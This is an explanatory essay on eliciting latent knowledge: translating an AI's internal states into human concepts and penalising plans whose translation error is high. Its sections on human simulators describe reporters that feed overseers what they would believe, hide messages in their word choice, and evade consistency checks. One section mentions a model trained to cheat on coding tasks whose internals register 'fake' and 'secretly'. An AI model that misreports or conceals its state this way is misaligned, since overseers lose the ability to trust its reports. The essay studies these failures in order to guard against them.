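# Using estimated generalisation error to flag unfamiliar machine states and penalise an agent for entering them

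## Machine states, human states and the trust region

An AI system that plans ahead needs an internal description of the world, but nothing in its training forces that description to use human concepts. People's values are about things they have concepts for, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault or whether the patients on a ward are getting better. To make the system act on those values, its designers need to translate between its description and human concepts. One way is to learn the translation from examples and estimate how wrong it is likely to be at each new state of the world. Where the estimate is high, the designers can raise a warning and subtract a penalty from the agent's score. This gives the agent a reason to prefer plans whose outcomes people could still describe correctly.

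The approach combines ideas from fields that developed mostly separately. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the attempt to make a model report information that its computation contains but its output leaves out. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike those a model learned from. In pessimistic reinforcement learning, an agent that learns from rewards judges uncertain actions by a low estimate of their value. Apart from a brief sketch in online discussion, nobody appears to have published a proposal that combines all three, or a test of one, so we can largely only infer how well they work together.

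### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the translation problem with a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them instead. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will record if the system carries out those actions. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the action sequence with the highest predicted rating.

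The ratings depend on what the camera shows, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, earns the same rating as a plan that protects the diamond. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to keep up with their own security system.

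The predictor, however, must already contain the missing information. If it correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, its computation must register the tampering somewhere, even though the screen doesn't show it.

The problem can arise without tampering. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values refer to, describes a hypothetical AI that shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that barely appears in the pictures. The person ranks the two worlds about equally, although they would strongly prefer the one without the genocide if they knew about it. They care about what happens in the world, and a sample of images can easily miss it.

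### Two descriptions of one room

A machine state, s_M, is the system's internal description of the world at one moment, and a human state, s_H, is a description in the concepts a person uses. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues picture both as Bayes nets, networks of variables whose links show what depends on what. The owner's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have one variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Neither net contains the other's variables, but a short rule connects them: find the diamond among the points, then check which of the owner's options covers those coordinates.

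The rule will often be longer. Suppose an AI describes everything as constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks whether this chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. Nothing in the machine state stays the same over that minute. The right answer is still "yes", because in the person's model the chair's persistence explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. So a machine state can be translatable even if it lacks a variable that the person's model has.

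Christiano and colleagues doubt that deep physical mismatches of this kind are likely, though physics provides clear examples. They also imagine a system that forecasts society from principles that never mention an individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the machine's internal structure is neither a finer nor a coarser version of ours and may not resemble anything a person would call a concept. They allow that language models might mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to locate. Some later work starts from this easier case. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) analyses linear translations, in which each human feature is a weighted sum of the machine's features. It notes that this closely resembles sparse autoencoders, tools that map a language model's internal activity onto features people can interpret.

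Utility has to cross the same gap. Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, an entry in a contest for solutions to the vault problem, writes the human's utility as a function U_H that accepts only human states. Nobody can apply it to a machine state directly. The proposed remedy is to learn a translation map F from machine states to human states and to score each machine state by what might be called its translated utility:

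U_H(F(s_M))

The true utility, U*(s_M), is the value the person would give that machine state if somebody described it to them correctly. This is easy to imagine for a diamond on a pedestal, but it is an idealisation for something nobody yet understands, since a correct description might take years of teaching. Christiano and colleagues offer what they call a rough proposal for making sense of it, in which a person hands the judgment to a slightly later and better-informed version of themselves, who hands it on again, until someone in the sequence understands the question. Any errors people make along the way carry through to the final judgment.

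### Direct translators and human simulators

Suppose the owner trains F on simple scenes in which the robberies are crude, a weak AI is in control, and people can tell exactly what is happening. At least two quite different maps would fit that data perfectly.

A direct translator converts the predictor's own variables into human ones, as the rule about coordinates does. A human simulator ignores most of those variables, predicts from the footage and the actions what a person watching would believe, and outputs that belief. On simple scenes the belief is true, so the two maps agree. When a plan replaces the diamond with a good fake, the direct translator outputs "the diamond is gone" and the human simulator outputs "the diamond is on its pedestal".

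The two maps make identical predictions on the training scenes, so their training losses are identical, and Christiano and colleagues found no argument that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would produce the direct translator. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If a person mislabels even one scene, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and fits the data better than the direct translator does. This outcome is a particular problem for a chain that watches for translation errors, because a human simulator's errors look just like good news.

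### Unfamiliar is different from wrong

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that can detect the limits of their own knowledge, defines out-of-distribution data as inputs that differ significantly from the training distribution, such as scenarios or classes absent from training. An input can meet this definition whether or not the model's output is correct. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) also separates unfamiliar inputs from errors, but treats detecting them as related problems and tests one signal on both, the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class. That probability tends to be lower for errors and unfamiliar inputs than for correct answers, although by itself it is a poor measure of how confident anyone should be in the output.

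Generalisation error measures wrongness on cases outside the training data. For a translation map, the error at one state is the gap between translated and true utility:

e(s_M) = |U_H(F(s_M)) − U*(s_M)|

Measuring the gap in utility is also useful because the error is zero when F is wrong only about details the owner doesn't care about, such as the colour of the vault's walls.

In textbooks, "generalisation error" more often means the average of such errors over a distribution D of states, E_D[e(s_M)]. This average can be low even when the error at an important state is large. Suppose a map is off by 0.1 at 999 states and by 6.5 at one more. The average error is about 0.106, which most engineers would accept. But an agent that searches for high scores doesn't draw states at random, and if the one large error is an overestimate, the search may lead directly to that state. A warning about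 a particular plan therefore needs to be based on the error at a particular state.

The trust region is the set of machine states where e(s_M) is small enough to act on. The term can also refer to a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) within which a learned function stays accurate. The phrase "far from any human state" can cover three different situations when it describes machine states outside the trust region, so picturing the region as the training data plus a margin is too simple.

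Suppose a diamond ends up on a shelf where no training scene put it. The machine state is out-of-distribution, but the rule that searches through coordinates works exactly as it did on the old ones, so the translation is right. Flagging this state as unfamiliar would be a false alarm, and an agent that avoided every such state would give up many good plans.

F can also mistranslate a familiar state. Viteri considers fitting F to pairs of machine and human states that occur together in simulated worlds. In some of those worlds, a sensor is faulty and only the AI has detected it. The machine state then includes the fault but the paired human state does not, so F learns a map that "forgets" that the sensors are broken. Measuring the state's distance from the training data would not reveal this error, because the state was in that data, perhaps many times.

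Machine states with no human counterpart are rarer than they sound, because a state with a strange cause can still have an ordinary description at the level people care about. Christiano and colleagues describe an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a fact about transistors that no human knows. The owner couldn't follow how the attack works but could still understand the question of whether someone has tampered with the camera, and a direct translator would answer it correctly. A strawberry that an AI assembles from scratch is a harder example. Human concepts don't settle which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so "is that really a strawberry?" may have no correct answer to translate into. F will still produce an answer, because a function has to output something, and U_H will then assign it a number.

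Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to the person and have an unambiguous answer. They think this may be enough for safety, because if it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. Their argument concerns which questions a model must answer, but one can infer from it a case for steering an agent away from states without human counterparts. The drawback is that a good state could be just as hard to describe as a bad one. For example, they suggest that judging whether some alien form of life has moral value may require new concepts. A penalty on everything indescribable would steer the agent away from states involving such life, whether or not it had moral value.

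### The chain and its origins

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Translate: compute F(s_M) and its utility, U_H(F(s_M)).
2. Estimate: compute ê(s_M), a guess at e(s_M) made without knowing U*(s_M).
3. Flag: raise a warning if ê(s_M) exceeds a threshold τ.
4. Penalise: have the agent maximise U_H(F(s_M)) − λê(s_M), where the weight λ sets how much utility each unit of estimated error costs.

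The idea of stopping or asking for help in unfamiliar states is older than the full chain from estimated error to penalty. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on user feedback to score outcomes, then training an agent to maximise the scores. They pointed out that learned models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data, but the reward model would have to be accurate in states the agent had never visited, to draw it towards good outcomes there and keep it away from bad ones. They knew of no principled solution. As a fallback, they suggested detecting out-of-distribution states and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training data until it covered every relevant case.

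*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a stricter variant, in which designers train the agent to halt whenever it meets a sufficiently out-of-distribution state. This confines the agent to the kind of situation it trained on. Hubinger noted that the outcome depends partly on how hard it is to train a model to distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution states, and that such a narrow system may be of limited use.

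Both suggestions respond to unfamiliarity. In the vault, they would interrupt the agent when a diamond is on a new shelf, but not when the familiar sensor fault occurs. Estimated error in utility is closer to what the owner cares about, and a graded penalty, unlike an all-or-nothing halt, lets the agent accept a little doubt in exchange for a large gain. That error is much harder to estimate, however, because U* is unavailable at the states where the agent needs the estimate.

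### Three plans for the vault

The following example compares three of the agent's plans, using invented utilities in arbitrary units. Plan A shuts the doors and leaves the diamond on its pedestal. Plan B moves the diamond between compartments while the thieves are in the building, which seldom happened in the training scenes but is easy to describe. Plan C ends in a state with no human counterpart, in which people would not call the diamond safe, stolen or destroyed. F translates that state as an exceptionally secure diamond.

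| Plan | Translated utility | Estimated error | Actual error | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| B | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| C | 9.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

The agent can compute only the translated utility and the estimated error. The other two columns require the true utility, which for plan C is the value the owner would settle on after a full and patient explanation. The example generously assumes good estimates. Each is slightly above the actual error, and the plan with the largest error also has the largest estimate.

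An agent that maximises translated utility alone picks plan C, expecting 9.5. The owner gets 3.0, when plan B would have given them 7.0.

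## Translating machine states into human states

Plan C won because the translation map interpreted a state with no human counterpart as one in which the diamond was exceptionally secure. Whether a map makes that mistake depends on how its designers learn it. One idea, a decade older than the vault problem, is to match the structure of the machine's model of the world to that of a person's.

### Moving a goal to a new set of concepts

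De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers defined its goal in terms of one model of the world, and which then adopts a better model. Suppose the goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and the old model explains temperature by the movement of atoms. If the new model is a quantum one in which atoms aren't basic objects, how to evaluate the goal is no longer obvious. The programmers could define the goal in terms of sensor readings, which both models share. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate the readings.

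He translates the utility function instead. If U assigns a number to each state of the old model O₀, and φ maps the new model O₁ back to O₀, then U∘φ assigns a number to each state of O₁. U∘φ has the same form as the translated utility U_H(F(s_M)).

To find φ, he restricts himself to models with finitely many hidden states. A table Tˣ gives the probability of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He looks for φ and a second map in the other direction, φ⁻¹ (which needn't be a true inverse), such that either model can simulate the other:

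φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ for every action x, and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

Under the first condition, translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting there and translating back should give about the same result as predicting directly in the new model. Under the second, the two models should predict the same readings. Matching conditions apply in the other direction.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five squares. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, a simple search mapped each end to the corresponding end and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old interior squares (0.503 and 0.496). The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which preserves the agent's original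 goal.

The corridor is an easy case, though, because both models share their actions and sensor readings. A map that swapped left and right would therefore fit badly. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models.

### Two routes to the next human state

Viteri applies a similar idea to an AI and a person. His contest entry describes each of them as an agent X with an internal state S_X and four functions:

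- Sensor_X turns the state of the world into an observation.
- Predict_X takes the agent's current internal state and a new observation, and returns its next internal state.
- Extract_X turns the internal state into what the agent expects to observe.
- Act_X turns the internal state into an action.

The definition grew out of a shorter one, without Extract_X, that he had posted online as scottviteri (2022), in *REPL's*.

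Collecting pairs of machine and human states that occur together would teach F to forget faults that only the machine has noticed. Viteri therefore compares two routes from the same machine state to a human state one step later. On the first route, the machine predicts and F translates the result. On the second, F translates the current state and the human model predicts from there:

s_H1 = F(Predict_M(s_M, o_M))

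s_H2 = Predict_H(F(s_M), o_H)

The observations o_M and o_H come from the same underlying state of the world. Training adjusts F to minimise

Dist(s_H1, s_H2) + μ|U_H(s_H1) − U_H(s_H2)|

Dist counts the steps on the shortest path between the two human states in a graph where each link is a transition the human model can make. Viteri prefers this to the distance between two lists of numbers because the machine could encode human states in a way that distorts that distance. The second term, with weight μ, makes F more sensitive to differences that affect utility.

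Suppose the diamond is in compartment 2 and plan B is about to move it. F translates the current state correctly, and the human model predicts "on its way to compartment 3", worth 7.5. But F is inaccurate for moving diamonds and translates the machine's next state as "gone", worth 0. If those two human states are three steps apart and μ is 0.5, the loss is 3 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 6.75. Training would push F towards translating moving diamonds correctly.

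Viteri represents the human state as the machine's simulation of a person's state of knowledge, so that a computer can compare it with the machine state. He suggests that real people's predictions could supervise Predict_H. F can therefore be no better than the simulation, and its translation could still be wrong even if the simulation is accurate.

He planned to test the method on a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The two agents would see coarse summaries of the grid, such as the maximum of each two-by-two block, and flip cells as their actions. Both would learn to predict, but the machine would train for longer. He would then learn F and measure how well one could reconstruct machine states from human states as the gap in sophistication grew. This would measure how much information F preserves, but F could preserve all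 of it and still label the states wrongly. A toy world allows a better check, because the experimenter can look at the grid and see whether the translation is true.

### A perfect score for the wrong map

Viteri gives an example of this himself. Let the machine and the person each have two states, Diamond and NoDiamond. To see what goes wrong, suppose that both agents predict that whatever is true now will stay true, and that the person values Diamond at 10 and NoDiamond at 0. Now take the map that swaps the labels and start from the machine's Diamond state:

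- Predict, then translate: Diamond stays Diamond, which F turns into NoDiamond.
- Translate, then predict: F turns Diamond into NoDiamond, which stays NoDiamond.

Both routes end at NoDiamond, so the distance is 0. Both translated utilities are 0, so the utility term is also 0. The swapped map therefore scores as well as the correct one, even though its generalisation error is 10 in both states. An agent that maximised its translated utility would try to get the diamond stolen. The utility term doesn't detect the swap because it compares one translated utility with another and never involves the true utility U*.

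Counting has the same problem. If both agents' states are whole numbers and both predict that the number will rise by one, F can add any constant without affecting the loss. Viteri assumes that real models have so many connections between states that exact ties won't occur.

Observations should break many ties. If the person in the swapped example sees the diamond through an accurate camera, Predict_H will move them from NoDiamond back to Diamond, and the two routes will disagree, which will count against the swapped map. But this only works when the observations are accurate, and the vault problem is about cases where they aren't.

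Because of this gap, the human simulator can achieve zero loss. Suppose F outputs whatever a person would believe after watching the footage so far. On the first route, the machine moves forward one frame and F outputs the person's belief after seeing that frame. On the second, F outputs their belief before the frame and Predict_H updates it. If Predict_H accurately models how the person updates, both routes give the same belief, so the loss is zero at every step, whether or not a thief has faked the footage. It stays zero even if the person later walks into the vault and finds the pedestal empty. This argument isn't in Viteri's entry, but it follows from the form of his loss as long as the machine state contains enough information to work out what the person believes.

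A direct translator may even score worse, because it might correctly put the person in the state "someone has corrupted the camera", from which they have no idea what will happen next. Viteri recognises part of this problem. He expects F to learn a "white lie" where a person would be fooled within a single prediction step, as long as the lie still leads the person to correct predictions. He argues that most tampering would still show up, since states with and without tampering should lead to quite different futures in the human model. He says he is unsure about a camera that thieves have permanently disconnected and replaced with a convincing simulation.

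Another possible defence is to require that F be reversible, so that it cannot merge the real diamond and the fake into one human state. Viteri's entry first requires this but later allows many machine states to share one human state. He had wanted reversibility to rule out a map that sends everything to a single unchanging belief, such as the heat death of the universe, because that map would also make the two routes agree. He came to think this unnecessary because a person who believed in the heat death and then saw a sun would change their mind. Reversibility would also prevent a good translation, which has to merge a great many states because a person's model is usually much simpler than the machine's.

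### What the ELK contest turned up

The contest that Viteri entered drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) groups about 90% of them into families and gives counterexamples to each family. Most of the counterexamples rely on the pessimistic assumption that predicting what a person will believe is simpler or faster than translating the machine state.

One family rewards a reporter (the model that answers questions about the predictor's state, playing the role of F) when its answers respond to differences that the footage doesn't show. A human simulator gives the same answer for the real diamond and a perfect fake, so it should earn less reward. But a modified simulator can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the worlds that would fit the footage. Its answers then vary with the machine state, though they have nothing to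 do with what happened. The same trick seems to work against a requirement that F be reversible, because arbitrary details of the human state could carry the extra information.

Other entrants trained the reporter to be useful to a second AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. A reporter trained this way can hide messages in its choice of words. If the rules prevent this, it can encode them in its answers about facts the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Avoiding irrelevant questions doesn't solve the problem, because when tampering is plausible, the footage doesn't settle whether it has occurred either.

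A third approach uses continuity. Across ten robberies, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly identical, but a human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". Penalising sudden flips would catch the human simulator if similar situations have similar machine states, but they might not. A predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences could represent opposite facts with sentences that differ only by the word "not".

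In the family most relevant to Viteri's method, a model of human reasoning does part of the predictor's work. The reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms, the human model reasons forward, and the reporter translates the result back. An earlier version of Viteri's loss had this structure, but he dropped it because two separate maps could together memorise the machine state. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is that the reporter could describe a fictional room containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. The human model would then do useful work by thinking about that computer, but its beliefs would have almost no connection to the real vault.

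Training several reporters and keeping those that agree fails if human simulators are easier to learn, because most of the reporters will then be human simulators and will agree with each other.

These worst-case arguments show that each extra condition on F needs its own argument for why the direct translator satisfies it more easily than a human simulator does. They don't establish that a particular network, trained in a particular way, would learn the bad reporter.

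### An impossibility theorem and its exits

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised part of this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a network of variables with causal links, and the AI's beliefs as another such network. They call an answer honest if it gives the most probable value according to the AI's own network. An evaluator, who may be a person, rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to the distributions in its environment.

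They prove two results about feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent ends up as an evaluation simulator, their more general term for the human simulator. The second result, which gives the paper its title, covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training:

- The training objective rewards the evaluator's best guess.
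- The evaluator is always right on the training distributions but wrong on at least one other.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Suppose an engineer labels the training code as correct or faulty and makes no errors. "Is this code correct?" and "What would the engineer say?" then have the same answer throughout training, but their answers differ when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

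Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, which removes the mismatch between machine and human concepts. The difficulty therefore remains even when translation is trivial. They also restrict questions to the values of variables and assume that the agent isn't mistaken about its observations. The result about learnable mistakes further requires a single decision and answers that affect only the reward. These conditions suit a question-answering system better than one that moves diamonds.

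The theorem shows only what may happen, not how likely it is, so honest agents could still be the usual outcome of ordinary training. It also doesn't rule out strategies that favour some capable agents over others, for instance by using evidence about their internals. Viteri's loss falls outside the theorem because it works on internal states rather than on graded answers. The direct translator and the human simulator also tie under this loss, but someone who could inspect the machine state closely enough might be able to break the tie.

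### Finding the machine state

All of this assumes that somebody can identify s_M. Viteri's notation gives the machine a labelled internal state and a separate prediction function, but nobody has marked which of the billions of numbers in a trained network describe the world.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a world model somewhere inside a capable agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals made of several steps in a finite, fully visible environment. They prove that an agent's choices reveal the probabilities with which its environment changes. Their algorithm offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and notes which one it pursues, since a competent agent will usually go for the likelier one. After enough such choices, the algorithm can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one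 state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. If an agent achieves at least 96% of the best rate on goals of up to 50 steps, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.10. With goals of up to 500 steps, the bound falls to about 0.03.

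They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. For the same 50-step agent, it allows an error of about 0.0065 on a transition with a probability of 0.001, which is more than six times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may not have to learn some unlikely transitions at all. Agents will often reach unfamiliar states through transitions like these.

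Their result also doesn't provide s_M. The goals refer to a list of environment states, so whoever runs the algorithm must already have that list. The algorithm also recovers how the environment behaves rather than how the agent represents it. Richens and colleagues show that it would recover the agent's own model if one assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally by that model, but the list of states would still have to be supplied.

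A more direct approach is to look at the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction in the activations for each word-piece in the model's vocabulary. Applied to new activations, the lens lists the words the model is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them.

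Changing the internal directions behind these readings can change the model's answer. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered, and swapping that direction for the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to rugby. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes asking the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Anthropic adds that Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

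The lens can also show things that a model's output leaves out, which is what the vault's owner needs. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model whose training by other researchers had taught it to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens ranked words such as "fake" and "secretly" highly at the start of the model's reply, but those words were essentially absent from the lens's results for a comparison model.

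So for a language model, part of F may take little extra work, because the directions already have human words attached. But the component that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In one test, the researchers split the representation of a concept into the part that the lens could express and the rest. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The first part is therefore the right place to look for what a model can report, but other information still affects behaviour. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model named the language of a passage as French, yet continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

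The lens also produces a list of words rather than a human state. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it shows which concepts are active but not how they fit together. In the vault, "diamond", "camera" and "fake" could mean a fake diamond in front of a working camera or a real diamond behind a fake picture, and the owner would value the two very differently. The basic lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. A machine state with no human counterpart might produce an equally unintelligible reading or a few familiar but irrelevant words.

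### Matching by shape alone

If nobody can label a machine's internal states, their structure might still be enough to match them with human ones, as de Blanc and Viteri hoped. The best test so far of how well this works at scale matched machine representations with other machine representations. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent the meaning of a passage. Two embedding models give the same passage quite different numbers. The task was to translate one model's embeddings into the other's without ever seeing both models' embeddings of the same passage.

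Their system, vec2vec, translates embeddings between the two models' spaces through a shared space. Its training rewards translations that another network can't distinguish from real embeddings, that return to the original embedding when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between passages. The researchers trained it on two separate sets of a million passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. For each test passage, they checked whether the translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates.

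In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of passages for which this was true. The second is the average cosine similarity between translation and target, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Translation | Text like the training data | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.74 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.85 |
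| GTR to E5 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.53 / 0.80 | 0.01 / 0.82 |
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.85 |

It is impressive that this works at all, and it mostly held up on tweets, but it failed on medical records. In translations from GTR to E5, the share of correct matches fell from 84% on tweets to 1% on medical records. The average similarity barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82, so anyone monitoring only that would have missed the failure. Matching probably failed because medical records resemble one another, so a translation can be close to the correct record but closer still to another patient's.

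GTE and Stella are the exception, but both are built on the same network, BERT, and their embeddings of text resembling the training data matched perfectly without translation.

Jha and colleagues also tried optimal transport, which looks for the way to pair up two sets of points with the smallest total mismatch. One variant uses only the distances within each set, so it compares only their shapes. They gave these methods an advantage by supplying the full set of correct targets in shuffled order. Even so, for every pair of models built on different underlying networks, the share of correct matches rounded to zero.

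All of these models learned from text, for similar purposes. A person's concepts and the internal state of a system that controls a vault probably share less structure than these models do, and we don't have the person's concepts as a million lists of numbers. So these results are closer to an upper limit on what structure alone can do than to a forecast for F.

### Would the translated utility hold up in new states?

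One hopeful argument is that the designers may not need to worry much about unfamiliar states. An accurate predictor must already track the diamond, even in situations that no person has labelled. If F reads the diamond's location from the same variables, the translated utility should be about as reliable as the predictor. By contrast, nothing ensures that a utility function learned from labelled pictures will still track the diamond when the pictures become unusual.

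For plan B, this argument looks right. The rule that searches the coordinates for the diamond works whether or not anyone is moving it.

However, the argument assumes that F found the right variables. A human simulator also reads the machine's world model, but only the part that predicts people's beliefs. That part can also stay accurate in new situations, and the translated utility will then reliably track what the owner would think.

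The predictor might also stop using the variables that F reads. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's discussion of successive reporters, a predictor for the Game of Life might first represent the grid cell by cell, then start to represent it as gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. A translator for cells doesn't work on gliders, and adding a human simulator for the gliders may be easier than learning to translate them. F would then be a direct translator for some states and a human simulator for others, depending on how the predictor stored its knowledge.

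Plan C is harder still, because even a perfectly accurate predictor wouldn't help. Viteri accepts that where the machine's model doesn't fit the human one, F must use the closest match. Suppose that match is "exceptionally secure diamond", both now and one step later, and that the human model predicts that a secure diamond will stay secure. The two routes then agree and the loss is 0, but the error in utility is still 6.5. Because the loss can be low when the error is large, it is of limited use as a warning signal at new states.

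The hopeful argument is therefore a good reason to build F on the machine's world model rather than on camera footage. Doing so probably makes the trust region larger, but the argument doesn't show where the region ends.

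## Estimating the translation error at a new state

Nobody knows in advance where a translation map stops being accurate. The usual check on a learned function is to hold back some labelled examples, train on the rest, and average the errors on the held-back ones. For the vault, the designers could hold back 1,000 scenes with known true utility and average the gap between translated and true utility.

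The agent, however, needs an error estimate for one unfamiliar state. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain et al., 2021) calls a predictor's average error its risk and its expected error at a single input its point-wise risk. Error on a held-out set estimates only the risk. If a kind of state makes up one in every thousand scenes, a random held-out set of 1,000 scenes has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. The set may contain a few scenes like plan B's, but it won't contain any like plan C's.

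### What unlabelled states can reveal

It is often easy to collect new states and hard to label them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much the unlabelled states can tell us. They consider a classifier h that answers a yes/no question, such as whether the diamond is safe. It learns from labelled examples in a source distribution S and then has to work in a target distribution T, where the examples have no labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a class H satisfies

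ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d̂ + 4√( (2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ) + κ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the shares of target and source cases that h gets wrong.
- d̂ is the estimated divergence between the two distributions. Half of it is the largest difference between how often any two classifiers in H disagree on the target sample and how often they disagree on the source sample.
- The square-root term allows for sampling error. It depends on m′, the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, and d, a measure of how flexible the class H is.
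- κ is ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h* is the classifier in H with the lowest combined error on both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues call this term λ, the letter already in use for the penalty weight.

The designers can estimate everything on the right except κ, which includes an error rate on the target distribution and so requires target labels.

Suppose that half the training scenes have a diamond on the pedestal, half have an empty pedestal, and the footage is always accurate. In the new scenes the footage looks exactly the same, but every diamond on the screen is a fake. If H contains only classifiers that read the footage, a human simulator has a source error of 0. The divergence is also 0, because any two classifiers disagree equally often on identical footage. With enough samples the square-root term is small too. Yet the human simulator is wrong about half of the new scenes,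 and κ accounts for all of that error. Any classifier that reads only footage must be wrong about either the real diamonds or the fakes, so κ is 0.5. Without labels, nobody could tell this case from one in which every diamond was real and κ was 0.

If the classifiers could read the machine state and H included a direct translator, κ would fall to 0. The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training scene and disagree on half of the new ones, so half the divergence would be at least 0.5. This would be an improvement, because the error would appear in a term that the designers can estimate. However, the bound would be just as high for the direct translator, even though it makes no mistakes.

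Ben-David and colleagues mostly had milder changes in mind, such as giving one group's spam filter to a new user. People largely agree about what spam is, so it is reasonable to assume κ is small. There is no similar reason to assume this for states the owner can't describe. The sampling term is also large in practice. It is about 0.57 with d = 10, which is tiny for a neural network, 10,000 samples from each distribution and δ = 0.05, while the maximum possible error rate is 1. The bound also covers only the average error over the target distribution.

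### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Lahlou and colleagues estimate the point-wise error directly, by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Adapted to the vault, their method would work like this:

1. Train F on some of the labelled scenes.
2. Run F on the remaining labelled scenes and record its error at each.
3. Train a second model to predict that error from the state.
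4. At a new state, use the second model's output as ê(s_M).

F must not be trained on the scenes used in step 2. Its errors are smaller on scenes it was trained on, so a second model that learned from those errors would underestimate the errors elsewhere. In the original method, the designers also subtract an estimate of the randomness that no predictor could remove. If they don't have an estimate, they can skip the subtraction, which is the more cautious choice.

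The difficulty is that the second model also has to generalise to unfamiliar states. Lahlou and colleagues give it extra inputs, such as the density of training data near the new case and how much several models' predictions for it vary. They also create unfamiliar cases. In an image experiment, they trained a trial classifier without some of the categories and recorded its errors on those categories. The vault's designers could do the same by training a trial map without any scenes in which the diamond moves, then measuring how badly it translates those scenes. This would probably help with plan B, but it's less clear that it would help with plan C, because people know how to describe every scene the designers could leave out.

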